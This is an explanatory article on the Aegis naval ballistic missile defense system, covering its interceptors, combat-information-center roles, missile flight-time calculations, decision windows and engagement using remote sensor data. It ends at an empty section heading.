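# Engagement timelines and operator judgment in Aegis ballistic missile defense

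## Aegis, its interceptors and its watch team

Aegis is the combat system aboard nearly all of the United States Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It connects a radar to computers, displays, vertical launchers and several kinds of missile, and the crew uses it to operate the ship in combat. Engineers developed it in the 1970s to defend against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles, and threats on and under the water, and it first went to sea in 1983. About two decades later, the Navy added ballistic missile defense through new software, more computing power and new interceptors, which are missiles fired to destroy incoming missiles.

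Not every Aegis ship can defend against ballistic missiles. *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists 83 American Aegis ships for 2025 and cites a Navy projection that 63 would be capable of missile defense by fiscal 2026. Japan's Aegis ships can also intercept ballistic missiles. Those of South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway could not as of March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025).

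### From radar to launcher

The Navy developed Aegis during the Cold War to protect aircraft carriers from Soviet bombers and warships, which could launch many cruise missiles at a carrier almost simultaneously. The Navy knew that its weapons of the 1950s and 1960s could not stop such an attack. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then head of the Aegis program at the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops these weapons, described this history in late 2021 in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. He brought a January 1973 briefing by Wayne Meyer, the officer whom the Navy remembers as the father of Aegis. Meyer listed five requirements: the system had to work in bad conditions and under jamming, react quickly, carry enough missiles, almost never break down, and cover a wide area. Druggan emphasized reaction time. His engineers measure delay in milliseconds, and he said that any delay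 can be lethal.

*The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, divides the Aegis sequence into detection, tracking, engagement and firing. The SPY-1 radar, or the newer SPY-6 on the latest destroyers, sends out signals and picks up the echoes. The Command and Decision software merges reports from several sensors into a single file for each object. Operators select a weapon, and the Weapon Control System then calculates when to fire and where the interceptor should meet its target. The missile leaves from the Mark 41 launcher, a block of vertical cells set into the deck.

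A track is the system's running estimate of an object's position and velocity. It is an estimate because the symbol on the screen marks where the object was when the radar pulse reached it, and the object has moved since. Druggan also described a slight error in the ship's estimate of its own position, as well as errors in the radar beam and the interceptor's flight. Engineers add all of these up in what they call an error budget. The total matters more against ballistic missiles than against aircraft because an object travelling at three kilometers a second covers 300 meters in a tenth of a second, and the main Aegis interceptor has to strike its target directly.

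A fire-control solution is a computed launch time and intercept point accurate enough to fire on. A track can be accurate enough to display but too imprecise to produce a fire-control solution. Druggan made the same distinction when he contrasted "fire control quality" data with links that pass general information for which exact timing does not matter.

A cue is data from one sensor that another uses to direct its search. The Missile Defense Agency's *MDA Glossary*, from the early 2000s, has an entry for this kind of search, which it calls "cued operation". An Aegis ship can receive cues from distant sensors through C2BMC (Command, Control, Battle Management and Communications), the US network that links missile defense sensors, weapons and commanders.

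An engagement, as used here, runs from the decision to attack an incoming missile to the interceptor's hit or miss. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's common doctrine for the military on the subject, defines an engagement as "an attack against an air or missile threat," which leaves open when the attack starts. Counting from the decision includes the human part of the engagement, so one can ask who made the decision and how long it took.

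### Adding ballistic missiles to the job

The push to use Aegis against ballistic missiles goes back to 1991, when a senior Pentagon requirements council asked for better protection of American forces overseas. Congress funded two Navy programs in 1994. Navy Area adapted an existing air defense missile to hit ballistic missiles as they came down through the atmosphere, while Navy Theater Wide needed a new interceptor that could reach them in space. The Pentagon canceled Navy Area in 2001. Navy Theater Wide was renamed several times, and by 2002 it had become Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense.

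The ships' radar needed longer range and more sensitive signals to find and follow objects in space, and the software had to tell a warhead from the debris flying with it. The military-standard computers on board could not handle the extra load, so engineers added commercial computers alongside them. The first version of the new software, which several ships took to the Pacific in 2004, could only track missiles and report them. In 2005 the cruiser USS Lake Erie became the first ship with a version that could fire, and by 2008 eighteen ships had it.

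On these early ships, SPY-1 could watch space only by searching less for aircraft and cruise missiles, and the ship's own defenses were badly weakened during missile defense patrols. According to CSIS, ships could do missile defense or everything else, so they usually worked in pairs. A later software version restored some self-defense, though the Navy did not rely on it heavily. Morton (2016), in *The Aegis Warship*, traces the difficulty to the radar's separate signal processor for ballistic missiles and notes that the trade-off limited air defense "to an unknown extent."

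The remedy was an upgrade called Baseline 9, which reached its first destroyers in the mid-2010s. Its new processor handles both kinds of radar signal and lets the radar use two beams instead of one, so a single ship can guard against aircraft and ballistic missiles at roughly the same time. In a November 2014 test, a destroyer hit a short-range ballistic missile while also engaging two stand-ins for cruise missiles. In *Aegis BMD*, its account of the program for fiscal 2015, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) said the test did not fully stress the system, since it involved one ballistic missile and two slow targets. The office asked for more flight tests and modeling before anyone quantified the system's effectiveness. Fuller performance figures for the previous version are in a classified report from December 2014.

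With Baseline 9, the captain no longer had to choose whether to leave air or ballistic missile threats only partly covered. The same watch team, in the same room, now dealt with both.

### The phases of flight and the interceptors

A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight, during the boost phase. It then coasts along a path determined largely by gravity and its speed when the engines stop. The midcourse phase follows boost, and for the missiles that concern Aegis, much of it takes place above the atmosphere. The terminal phase begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere and ends when it detonates or hits the ground. The Missile Defense Agency also lists a post-boost phase between boost and midcourse, but three phases are enough to describe where the Aegis interceptors work.

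Under American doctrine, a ballistic missile is short-range if it can fly up to 600 nautical miles (about 1,100 kilometers), medium-range up to 1,500 (about 2,800 kilometers), intermediate-range up to 3,000 (about 5,600 kilometers) and intercontinental beyond that. The Aegis program focused mainly on the first three classes, although one of its interceptors destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile in a 2020 test.

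Standard Missile-3, or SM-3, intercepts warheads in midcourse, above the atmosphere. After the rocket stages burn out, a small kinetic vehicle separates, steers itself into the path of the incoming warhead and destroys it by collision, without an explosive charge. Three versions are in use. Block IB has a better seeker and steering than Block IA. Block IIA, which the United States and Japan developed together, is 21 inches wide along its whole length, while the earlier versions narrow to 13.5 inches above the booster. The extra width holds more fuel, which makes the missile faster and lets it defend a much larger area.

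A ship that fires an SM-3 is often protecting somebody else. When the missile was first used in combat, in April 2024, two destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean fired between four and seven SM-3s at Iranian missiles heading for Israel, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The Iranian missiles posed no evident danger to the ships.

SM-6 intercepts ballistic missiles inside the atmosphere, in the terminal phase. It explodes close to the target and hits it with fragments, and the crew can also use it against aircraft and cruise missiles. It first intercepted a ballistic missile in July 2015. In December 2023 the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that SM-6 was the only interceptor available for even a limited defense against hypersonic weapons, which maneuver at very high speed in the upper atmosphere. A terminal intercept protects a smaller area than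 a midcourse one, and that area may well include the ship itself. The Navy wanted a weapon of this kind in large part because of China's DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile.

Most SM-2s are designed for use only against aircraft and cruise missiles, but the SM-2 Block IV is an exception. After the Navy Area program ended, the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy modified 75 Block IVs as a stopgap for terminal defense, and the first of them destroyed a short-range ballistic missile in a 2006 test. SM-6 has taken over their role.

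No Aegis interceptor works in the boost phase. The earliest a ship can hit a missile is in midcourse, with an SM-3. If that fails, the ship can use an SM-6 in the terminal phase, provided it is close enough to where the warhead is coming down.

### The people in the combat information center

The crew fights from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens inside the ship. For *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed serving and retired surface warfare officers about the work there. Between 10 and 20 sailors are on watch at any time. Everybody wears a headset, typically with a different circuit in each ear. A retired cruiser captain said that a visitor would find the room calm. The senior officers share a large-screen display, so more than one person can see the whole picture.

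The commanding officer is accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship. Druggan insisted that this holds even when the system acts on rules the crew loaded beforehand, saying "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap." A destroyer's commanding officer usually holds the rank of commander.

The tactical action officer leads the watch and keeps track of every threat around the ship, in the air, on the surface and underwater. An officer one rank below the ship's captain can do the job. A lieutenant commander was standing the watch aboard the destroyer USS Mitscher in December 2025, according to the caption of a US military photograph, *USS Mitscher (DDG 57) officer stands TAO watch in ship CIC* (DVIDS, 2025).

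The air and missile defense watchstanders track and identify what is overhead, warn of incoming missiles, and pass firing orders to the ship's weapons. Many are enlisted specialists called fire controlmen, and the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (Aegis) (FCA)* (2025) lists their duties by grade. Petty officers third class, the most junior petty officer grade, track, evaluate and engage "space or ballistic contacts". Petty officers first class, two grades higher, recommend how to classify those contacts. Petty officers third class also configure Aegis to the commanding officer's battle orders and perform pre-planned responses to those orders. So the sailor at the console during an engagement is at least partly carrying out decisions the captain made earlier, possibly days before. The Navy's list does not show how much is left to decide at the moment of firing.

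Aegis Ashore uses much the same arrangement on land, with the SPY-1 radar, Aegis computers and vertical launchers at a fixed site. The sites at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland can each hold up to 24 SM-3s, and a third site in Hawaii is used for testing. A destroyer has about 300 sailors, while Druggan said the Romanian site has about 33 in each rotation, divided into three watch sections. That is about eleven people per watch, close to the low end of the range for a ship's combat information center. The site needs fewer people mostly because it has no need for jobs such as running engines, hunting submarines and feeding a crew at sea. The Romanian site operates under NATO control, and its commander has the same rank as a destroyer's captain.

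Watermolen describes Aegis operators selecting the weapon, but also automation that "minimizes operator dependency" and cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds. Both descriptions fit because the crew can set how much the system does on its own long before anything appears on the radar. When a missile's whole flight lasts minutes, which decisions do people make, and when?

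## Flight times and the time left to decide

The time left to decide depends first on how long the missile is in flight, which depends mostly on the distance to its target. A short calculation from basic mechanics gives a good estimate of how long the missile coasts.

### From range to flight time

Start with flat ground, no air, and a missile that leaves the ground at its full speed v, at an angle θ above the horizontal. Its upward speed is v sin θ. Gravity (g) needs v sin θ / g seconds to stop the climb, and the fall takes just as long, so the flight lasts T = 2v sin θ / g. In that time the missile covers a distance R = v² sin 2θ / g. An angle of 45 degrees reaches a given distance with the least speed, and the resulting path is the minimum-energy trajectory. Putting 45 degrees into both equations and eliminating v leaves

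T = √(2R/g)

With g at 9.81 meters per second squared, a missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers flies for 452 seconds, or about 7.5 minutes. Flight time increases with the square root of range, so a missile with ten times the range flies for only about three times as long.

Over longer distances the ground curves away beneath the missile, and gravity weakens a little as it climbs. Both effects keep it up longer. The path is then part of an ellipse around the Earth's center. Shudde (1976), in *Nonsymmetric ballistic range, height, time-of-flight and optimal flight path angle computations*, worked out the steps for a programmable pocket calculator, assuming a spherical Earth with no rotation and no atmosphere. For a minimum-energy flight that starts and ends at ground level, his equations reduce to three lines:

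a = Rₑ(1 + s) / 2

cos δ = (1 − 3s) / (1 + s)

T = √(a³/μ) × (δ + sin δ)

Here Rₑ is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers) and μ is its gravitational constant (398,600 km³/s²). The angle between launch point and target, seen from the Earth's center, is R/Rₑ in radians, and s is the sine of half that angle. The length a is half the long axis of the ellipse, and δ is an auxiliary angle, also in radians. For a range of 1,000 kilometers, s is 0.078, a is 3,435 kilometers and δ is 0.78, which gives a flight time of 474 seconds.

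| Range | Flat Earth | Round Earth | Highest point (round Earth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 4.1 min | 4.2 min | 74 km |
| 1,000 km | 7.5 min | 7.9 min | 240 km |
| 3,000 km | 13.0 min | 14.9 min | 655 km |

The flat-Earth formula is accurate enough at a range of 300 kilometers, but it underestimates the flight time by almost two minutes at 3,000 kilometers. The round-Earth formula gives 21.9 minutes for a missile with a range of 5,500 kilometers. As a rough check, an analyst quoted in iNFOnews' *Missile Defence 101* says that an intercontinental missile usually covers its first 5,500 kilometers in a little more than 20 minutes.

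None of these figures includes the boost phase, when the missile's engine is running. A committee of the US National Academies, which compared missile defense concepts for Congress in 2012, put this phase at 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the missile's range and propellant. Adding all of it to the figures above slightly overstates the total, because the missile is already climbing and covering ground during boost.

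### Higher and lower paths

An attacker doesn't have to use the minimum-energy trajectory. On flat ground, the flight time for range R and launch angle θ is T = √(2R tan θ / g). A 1,000-kilometer flight lasts 7.5 minutes on the minimum-energy trajectory, 9.9 minutes on a lofted trajectory launched at 60 degrees, and 5.7 minutes on a depressed trajectory launched at 30 degrees. The lofted and depressed trajectories each require about 7 percent more launch speed than the minimum-energy one.

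Shudde's worked example shows that, near the best angle for range, an attacker can shorten the flight while giving up little range. The missile is moving at 10,000 knots (5.1 kilometers per second) when its engine stops. At 40 degrees it then travels 3,624 kilometers in 18.3 minutes, and at 30 degrees it travels 3,571 kilometers in 15.0 minutes. The lower path shortens the flight by more than three minutes and reduces the range by 53 kilometers.

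Flatter, or depressed, trajectories put heavier air loads on the booster, heat the warhead more and reduce accuracy. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, accounted for these effects in submarine-launched missiles and still concluded that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases on such trajectories at up to about 2,000 kilometers, and possibly 3,000.

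Flight time can also be calculated from the missile's peak altitude H alone, as T = √(8H/g), so a missile that stays low lands sooner. North Korea's KN-23, a short-range missile that Russia has fired at Ukraine, flew 430 kilometers in a July 2019 test and climbed only to 50 kilometers, according to 38 North's *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea's KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM* (2026). Ignoring drag and the engine burn, the formula gives a flight time of about 3.4 minutes, compared with 4.9 minutes for a minimum-energy flight of the same range. A low path also keeps the missile below a radar's horizon for longer, which further shortens the time the defender has to respond.

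Lofting, by contrast, lengthens the total flight. In October 2024 North Korea sent an intercontinental missile almost straight up. According to state media figures in CSIS's *Hwasong-19*, it reached about 7,700 kilometers and flew for 86 minutes but landed only 1,001 kilometers away. All of the additional time was in space. A warhead falling from that height reaches roughly 8 kilometers per second and crosses the last 40 kilometers in about five seconds, so a lofted shot leaves more time for a ship with midcourse interceptors but less for one that has to wait for the terminal phase.

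### The decision window

The crew gets only part of the flight. The decision window is the time between the first usable fire-control solution and the last moment at which a launch can still succeed:

decision window = latest useful launch time − time of first fire-control solution

Detection, burnout and tracking all delay the first solution. A missile 1,000 kilometers away has to climb to nearly 80 kilometers before it clears the radar's straight-line horizon. The radar's power may limit its range before the horizon does. According to a 2018 press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the new SPY-6 can detect missiles more than 1,000 kilometers away, more than twice as far as SPY-1, which suggests a range of about 500 kilometers for the older radar. Even after detection, a missile's course isn't settled until its engine burns out, because each further second of thrust moves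 the impact point. The radar then has to follow the missile long enough to reduce the errors in the track.

The interceptor's flight time limits how long the crew has to decide. If the last possible intercept is eight minutes after the attacking missile's launch and the interceptor needs three minutes to get there, the crew has to fire within five minutes of that launch.

A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers on a minimum-energy path lands about 9.4 minutes after launch if its engine burns for 90 seconds. If the ship detects it at burnout and needs one minute of tracking, the first fire-control solution comes at 2.5 minutes. If the minimum altitude for an SM-3 intercept is 100 kilometers, the missile falls below it at about 8.5 minutes, 56 seconds before impact. Allowing three minutes for the interceptor's flight, the ship must launch it by 5.5 minutes.

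The decision window is then 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 minutes, about a third of the flight. This estimate depends on assumed values for the burn, the tracking time, the floor and the interceptor's flight time. Each second of delay in detection or tracking shortens the window by a second, because the deadline does not change.

The ship's position can matter more than any of this. A ship near the target, relying on a radar that reaches 500 kilometers, would first detect the missile just after the top of its path, about five and a half minutes after launch. On the same assumptions, the window would close at about the moment of detection. A shorter interceptor flight could recover some of the lost time, and data from distant sensors can open the window much earlier.

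### NATO's diagram and the test record

NATO's *Ballistic Missile Intercept*, a one-page public diagram, puts engine burnout at 25 percent of the missile's total flight time, interceptor launch at 50 percent and intercept at 75 percent. For the 9.4-minute flight above, those points come at 2.4, 4.7 and 7.1 minutes. The launch falls inside the calculated window, with about 50 seconds to spare.

The percentages can't hold for every missile. In an example from the National Academies, a liquid-fueled intercontinental missile burns for about 250 seconds of a roughly 40-minute flight, so it burns out about 10 percent of the way through. NATO's figure of 25 percent suits shorter-range missiles better, but it is still too high for one that burns out in 90 seconds.

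Missile Defense Agency news releases provide a way to check the other two figures. The Congressional Research Service reprinted many of these releases in an October 2018 edition of its Aegis report. The times below are measured from the target's launch. Most come from clock times rounded to the minute, so an entry could be off by almost a minute.

| Test and firing ship | Target, as the release describes it | SM-3 launch | SM-3 flight | Result |
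|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007, USS Lake Erie | Two targets with no separating warhead | about 2 min | about 2 min | Both hit |
| November 2008, JS Chokai | Ballistic missile | about 3 min | about 2 min | Miss |
| July 2009, USS Hopper | Short-range | about 2 min | about 2 min | Hit |
| October 2009, JS Myoko | Medium-range | about 4 min | about 3 min | Hit |
| October 2010, JS Kirishima | 1,000 km class | not given | about 3 min | Hit |
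| April 2011, USS O'Kane | Intermediate-range | about 11 min | not given | Hit |
| September 2011, USS Lake Erie | Short-range | about 90 s | not given | Miss |

The Myoko test is the closest match to the worked example. The target was medium-range, according to the test's release, which gives no distance. It has the same target code in the agency's test list as the 1,000-kilometer-class missile of 2010, so the two were probably similar. The ship fired about four minutes after the target's launch and hit it at about seven minutes. In a 9.4-minute flight, those times are 43 and 74 percent of the way through, close to NATO's 50 and 75 percent.

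NATO's diagram can also be compared with the tests without guessing the total flight time. In the diagram, the interceptor launches two-thirds of the way to the intercept. In the four tests with both launch and intercept times, it launched between half and three-fifths of the way. The test crews fired somewhat earlier than the diagram implies, which is unsurprising because the organizers had positioned the ships for the shot.

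The intermediate-range test of April 2011 also fits loosely. A target of that class flies for 17 to 25 minutes, including the burn, so an interceptor launch at 11 minutes comes 44 to 65 percent of the way through the flight. The ship fired using data from a distant radar.

These times show when crews fired, not how long they could have waited. The releases also omit when the first fire-control solution appeared, so the decision window can't be calculated from them. According to a press report in the same collection, the Japanese crew that made a successful intercept in 2007 had the advantage of knowing beforehand when the target would launch. The Chokai's crew did not know, but still launched an interceptor in about three minutes. The interceptor missed because of a fault that the program's manager later traced to the assembly line.

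### One shot, two shots, or a shot and a look

An interceptor can fail, so the crew has to decide how to use a second one. Under shoot-look-shoot, they fire once, see whether the target survives, and fire again only if it does. In a salvo, they fire two or more interceptors close together without waiting for the first result.

Shoot-look-shoot uses fewer missiles than a two-missile salvo. By the Congressional Research Service's count, SM-3s had hit their targets in 32 of 41 test attempts, or 78 percent, by late October 2018. Test results are no guide to the odds in combat, but suppose that every shot had a 78 percent chance of hitting and that failures were independent. Either method would then stop the target 95 percent of the time, but the salvo would always use two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot would use 1.2 on average. A ship carries a limited number of interceptors, and Swicker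 warned in *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense from the Sea*, written for naval commanders in the late 1990s, that a ship that had used up its SM-3s would have to leave its patrol area for port to get more.

Assessing the first shot before firing a second takes time, because the first interceptor must complete its flight and the sensors must then establish whether it destroyed the warhead or only something flying beside it. The second interceptor must still launch before the latest useful launch time, so the first flight and the assessment together have to fit inside the decision window.

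Against the 1,000-kilometer missile, the crew doesn't have time to fire, assess the result and fire again. The first interceptor's three-minute flight and an assumed 30 seconds of assessment take 3.5 minutes, but the firing window lasts only 3. The crew would have to fire the first shot 2 minutes after the missile's launch, half a minute before they had a firing solution. Against a 3,000-kilometer missile with a two-minute burn, the same assumptions give a window of about ten minutes. That is enough time for both shots and the assessment between them, with more than six minutes left over, provided that some sensor tracks the missile from early in its flight.

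The National Academies committee valued early intercepts because they add "shot opportunities that use interceptors more efficiently". A SpaceNews commentary on the committee's report also urged shoot-look-shoot over salvo fire. The advice is sound when the crew has time to see whether the first shot hit before firing again. Otherwise, the crew must choose between firing one interceptor and two, and has good reason to fire two when protecting a city or a carrier. The Missile Defense Agency's *MDA Test Successfully Intercepts Ballistic Missile Target* (2023) describes an Aegis ship stopping a medium-range target in the terminal phase with "a single salvo of two interceptors", both SM-6s.

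The 95 percent figure, however, makes the salvo look more reliable than it is. A second missile makes up for a defect in the first, such as the one in the Chokai's missile, but it helps much less with an error that affects both. If the ship has mistaken a decoy for the warhead, both interceptors may chase the decoy, whereas checking the result of the first shot before firing again gives the crew a chance to notice the mistake. A salvo also requires the crew to commit both missiles before learning anything from either.

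### When the ship is the target

A ship can defend a distant city from beneath the middle of the missile's path or from near the launch site. Swicker advised commanders to put ships with the longer-reaching interceptor close to the enemy's launch areas, where they could engage a missile on the way up, in midcourse or on the way down, and to keep ships with terminal interceptors near whatever they were protecting. He noted that the longer-reaching system could not engage short-range missiles that stay low. Against those, a ship under attack has only its terminal interceptor and has to wait for the missile to approach.

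Waiting until the atmosphere starts to affect a warhead leaves very little time. The National Academies committee put the start of appreciable aerodynamic forces at an altitude of about 40 kilometers. Ignoring drag, which adds a little time, a warhead falls from there to the sea in about 40 seconds if the missile has a range of 300 kilometers, and in about 20 seconds if the range is 1,000 kilometers.

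Suppose the ship's interceptor climbs at an average of one kilometer per second and the crew wants the intercept between 40 and 15 kilometers up. Against the 300-kilometer missile, the interceptor has to leave the ship 80 seconds before impact to meet the target at the top of that band, and 28 seconds before impact to meet it at the bottom. The launch window is therefore about 50 seconds. For a 1,000-kilometer missile, it is less than 40. These are estimates from geometry, and the real figures for SM-6 may differ, but no plausible change would extend the window to several minutes.

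A crew that has tracked a purely ballistic missile since burnout can at least decide before those seconds begin. The early track is a poor guide to where a maneuvering missile will land. In 38 North's simulations of the two KN-23 flights of July 2019, both missiles followed the same depressed path at first. One came down at 430 kilometers, while the other used its fins for lift, pulled up, and flew 690 kilometers. A prediction based on the shared part of the path would have been wrong by 260 kilometers for one of them.

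If the crew can trust only radar data from below 40 kilometers and needs five seconds to settle the track, the window against the 300-kilometer missile shrinks to about seven seconds. Against the 1,000-kilometer missile there is no window, because the last useful interceptor launch comes before the warhead reaches 40 kilometers. Maneuvering slows the attacking missile, however, which makes a late intercept easier. One KN-23 would have been barely supersonic by the end of a September 2021 test.

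Maneuvers can also defeat a crew that has reacted quickly and reasoned well. In 38 North's example, a land-based Patriot unit calculates that a missile will fall outside the area it defends and holds fire to save scarce interceptors. The missile then turns toward the defended area when it is too late for the unit to respond.

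## Firing on data from satellites and distant radars

A ship near the target may not detect a missile with a 1,000-kilometer range until it is too late to fire an SM-3. The crew can still fire in time if a sensor closer to the launch site has tracked the missile and the data has reached the ship. The United States has built a network to supply this data, and Aegis crews have used it to hit targets that their own radar had not yet detected when they fired, or never detected at all.

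### What the horizon costs

A radar at sea level can't detect anything below its horizon, however powerful it is. Ignoring refraction, which bends the beam slightly toward the ground, the lowest altitude it can observe at a distance d is

h = d² / 2R

where R is the Earth's radius. A ship 1,500 kilometers from a launch site can therefore detect only what has climbed above about 177 kilometers. For a radar 500 kilometers away the figure is 20 kilometers, and a missile usually passes that altitude with its engine still burning.

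The 1,000-kilometer missile from the earlier worked example takes nearly two minutes after burnout to climb to 177 kilometers. If it is flying straight toward the ship, it clears the horizon sooner, about 80 seconds after burnout, because the distance shrinks as it climbs. The ship then needs a minute of tracking, so it has its first fire-control solution a little under four minutes after the missile's launch. A forward radar that had tracked the missile since burnout would have supplied one at 2.5 minutes. The latest useful time to launch an interceptor is still 5.5 minutes, so the horizon alone cuts the decision window from three minutes to just over one and a half.

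The loss would be greater for most ships, because the calculation assumes a radar that can detect a warhead 1,300 kilometers away, and the older SPY-1 probably reaches less than half that distance.

### From satellite to ship

The first warning normally comes from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of U.S. Space Force satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine. A system called BOA combines their observations and sends C2BMC a launch report and a track, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, DOT&E's assessment for fiscal 2025. In its report for fiscal 2019, DOT&E described BOA's data as covering objects that are still boosting, so another sensor has to follow the missile after its engine stops.

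That sensor is often an AN/TPY-2, a transportable radar that the military can station near a likely launch area. In 2011 one stood at Shariki in Japan and another in Israel. The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense FTM-15 Fact Sheet* sets out how its data reaches a ship:

1. The radar detects the missile as it enters the search area, tracks it and sends the track to C2BMC.
2. C2BMC matches the track to the reported launch and passes it to Link 16, the data network on which American and allied forces exchange tracks.
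3. The ship's Aegis computers process the Link 16 messages and compute a fire-control solution.
4. The ship's own radar starts searching the part of the sky where the missile should appear.
5. The computers keep updating the solution as new remote data arrives, and the crew launches the interceptor.

### What C2BMC decides

C2BMC is a set of workstations, software and communications links at military headquarters. Staff there use it to plan defenses, follow a battle and control some of the sensors. They can order a forward radar to search a particular area or to look where another sensor has reported something. By fiscal 2011 the software did more of this work with less operator input, according to DOT&E, which still described its battle management capabilities as "limited".

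C2BMC also selects which tracks to forward to the ship. A forward radar may be following several objects, and in the April 2011 test C2BMC "down-selected" the radar's tracks before sending them. The public accounts do not give the criteria. An object that C2BMC leaves out won't appear on the crew's screens unless another sensor reports it.

Its third job is to coordinate weapons, such as by keeping two units from firing at the same missile while another gets through. This coordination has developed slowly. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E found that Aegis had practiced only "rudimentary" coordination with the Army's THAAD interceptor batteries and none with Patriot.

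Nothing in these public descriptions indicates that C2BMC has the power to launch an SM-3. DOT&E noted in 2011 that weapons use their own command systems for engagements they conduct alone, and in that year's live test the ship computed the firing solution and its crew fired. The Missile Defense Agency's *Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications (C2BMC)* describes a broader role, in which commanders use the system to "dynamically manage" both sensors and weapons. The agency also planned in 2011 to add engagement recommendations, but these would only be advice. A senior officer could send an order over the network, but the order would come from the officer, not C2BMC, and the officer's right to give it would depend on the chain of command.

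### Three ways to use remote data

In a cued search, the remote data only directs the ship's radar. The radar can concentrate on a small patch of sky and find the missile sooner, but the missile still has to rise above the horizon and come within range. The first fire-control solution comes from the ship's own track, perhaps some seconds earlier than without the cue.

Launch on remote means firing on another sensor's data, with the ship's own radar taking over during the interceptor's flight. The crew can therefore have a firing solution before the ship detects the target. In a 2013 fact sheet, the Missile Defense Agency described the benefit as launching "earlier and farther downrange" than the ship's radar would allow. The target must still come into that radar's view before the interceptor arrives, so the crew can't use a solution if the planned intercept point is somewhere the radar will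 never cover.

Engage on remote removes that limit by letting the ship fire and complete the intercept on other sensors' data, without its own radar having to see the target. The remote track arrives no sooner than it does for launch on remote, but the crew can use solutions they would otherwise have to reject. The first usable solution may therefore come earlier, and the ship can defend against missiles that never enter its radar's view.

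| Method | Source of the first solution | Source of target data during the interceptor's flight | Main limit on the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued search | Ship's radar | Ship's radar | Ship must detect the target before firing |
| Launch on remote | Remote sensor | Remote sensor, then ship's radar | Ship must detect the target before the intercept |
| Engage on remote | Remote sensor | Remote sensor | Remote track must stay accurate, and the interceptor must be able to reach the target |

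The ship still has several tasks during an engage-on-remote shot. *ASNE BMD Panel* (Anderson 2011), by the then technical director of the Aegis missile defense program, describes the planned sequence. The ship receives the remote track and predicts the missile's launch and impact points. Once the crew has an order to engage, Aegis computes a solution and recommends a time to fire. The ship's SPY-1 radar tracks the departing SM-3 and sends it steering commands based on the remote data. Near the target, the kinetic vehicle's infrared seeker takes over guidance. The ship then assesses whether the intercept worked, in case there is time for another shot. If its radar can't observe the target, it needs data from another sensor for this assessment too.

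### FTM-15, FTM-20 and FTI-03

Three intercept tests show the progression from launch on remote to engage on remote. All three interceptors hit their targets.

| Test | Firing unit and interceptor | Target | Remote sensors | SM-3 launch after target launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM-15, April 2011 | USS O'Kane, Block IA | Intermediate-range, separating warhead | AN/TPY-2 radar on Wake Island | about 11 min |
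| FTM-20, February 2013 | USS Lake Erie, Block IA | Medium-range, no separating warhead | Two experimental satellites | about 5 min |
| FTI-03, December 2018 | Aegis Ashore test site in Hawaii, Block IIA | Intermediate-range, launched from an aircraft | Infrared satellites and AN/TPY-2 radar | not given |

In FTM-15, the target rose from Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands and flew northeast. Soldiers in Hawaii controlled the radar on Wake Island that tracked it, and sailors aboard the O'Kane, west of Hawaii, used that track to launch an interceptor. The ship's SPY-1 radar detected the target later and took over, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *MDA Flight Test Video* (2011).

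Participants in the test were not told when the target would launch, but the attack was not a surprise, because the scenario began with intelligence that an enemy was preparing to strike, and the O'Kane and the radar were already on alert. Engineers had also run the scenario twice in laboratories. The interceptor behaved abnormally in flight, and DOT&E judged that the fault could have affected the result under other conditions. The program later redesigned a gas regulator in the third stage to correct the fault.

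In FTM-20, satellites replaced the distant radar. Two Space Tracking and Surveillance System demonstrators tracked a target launched from Kauai, and C2BMC passed their track to the Lake Erie. The crew fired before SPY-1 had detected the target, according to the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2013). The test showed that a satellite track could be accurate enough to fire on. The target was simpler than the one in FTM-15 because its warhead stayed attached to the missile, so there was no separate booster to confuse with it.

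We can't calculate how many minutes the crews gained from the launch times alone, because the two targets had different ranges and the accounts omit when SPY-1 detected either of them. The Missile Defense Agency measured the benefit of FTM-15 in distance instead. It credited remote data with tripling the intercept range that Aegis missile defense was originally designed for, but gave neither the original range nor the extended one.

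FTI-03 was the first complete test of engage on remote. A C-17 transport aircraft released the target thousands of miles southwest of Hawaii, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *SM-3 Block IIA Launched From Aegis Ashore Successfully Intercepts Intermediate Range Ballistic* (2018). C2BMC built tracks from infrared satellite data and an AN/TPY-2 radar, and sailors at the Aegis Ashore site used those tracks to fire an interceptor, which hit the target. An agency spokesman quoted in Chin's *US Successfully Intercepts IRBM Target in SM-3 IIA Test* (2018) said that the site never had its own track of the target.

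The military began using the capability almost immediately. Lockheed Martin (2019) reported that C2BMC's version went to the American commands for Europe and the Middle East in fiscal 2019, and one of the company's directors said it gave forces "more time to react to threats". In November 2020, the destroyer USS John Finn used engage on remote against the intercontinental-range target mentioned earlier.

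A forward ship can also supply the track. During a May 2019 exercise, a destroyer tracked a short-range target, and the Hawaii test site used the destroyer's data to fire a simulated SM-3. The test site's computers treated the site as being in a different location.

These tests show that the method works against one target at a time under prepared conditions. In a large attack, the network would have to distinguish many missiles from one another and from their boosters and debris. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment notes that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic.

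### Space sensors in 2026

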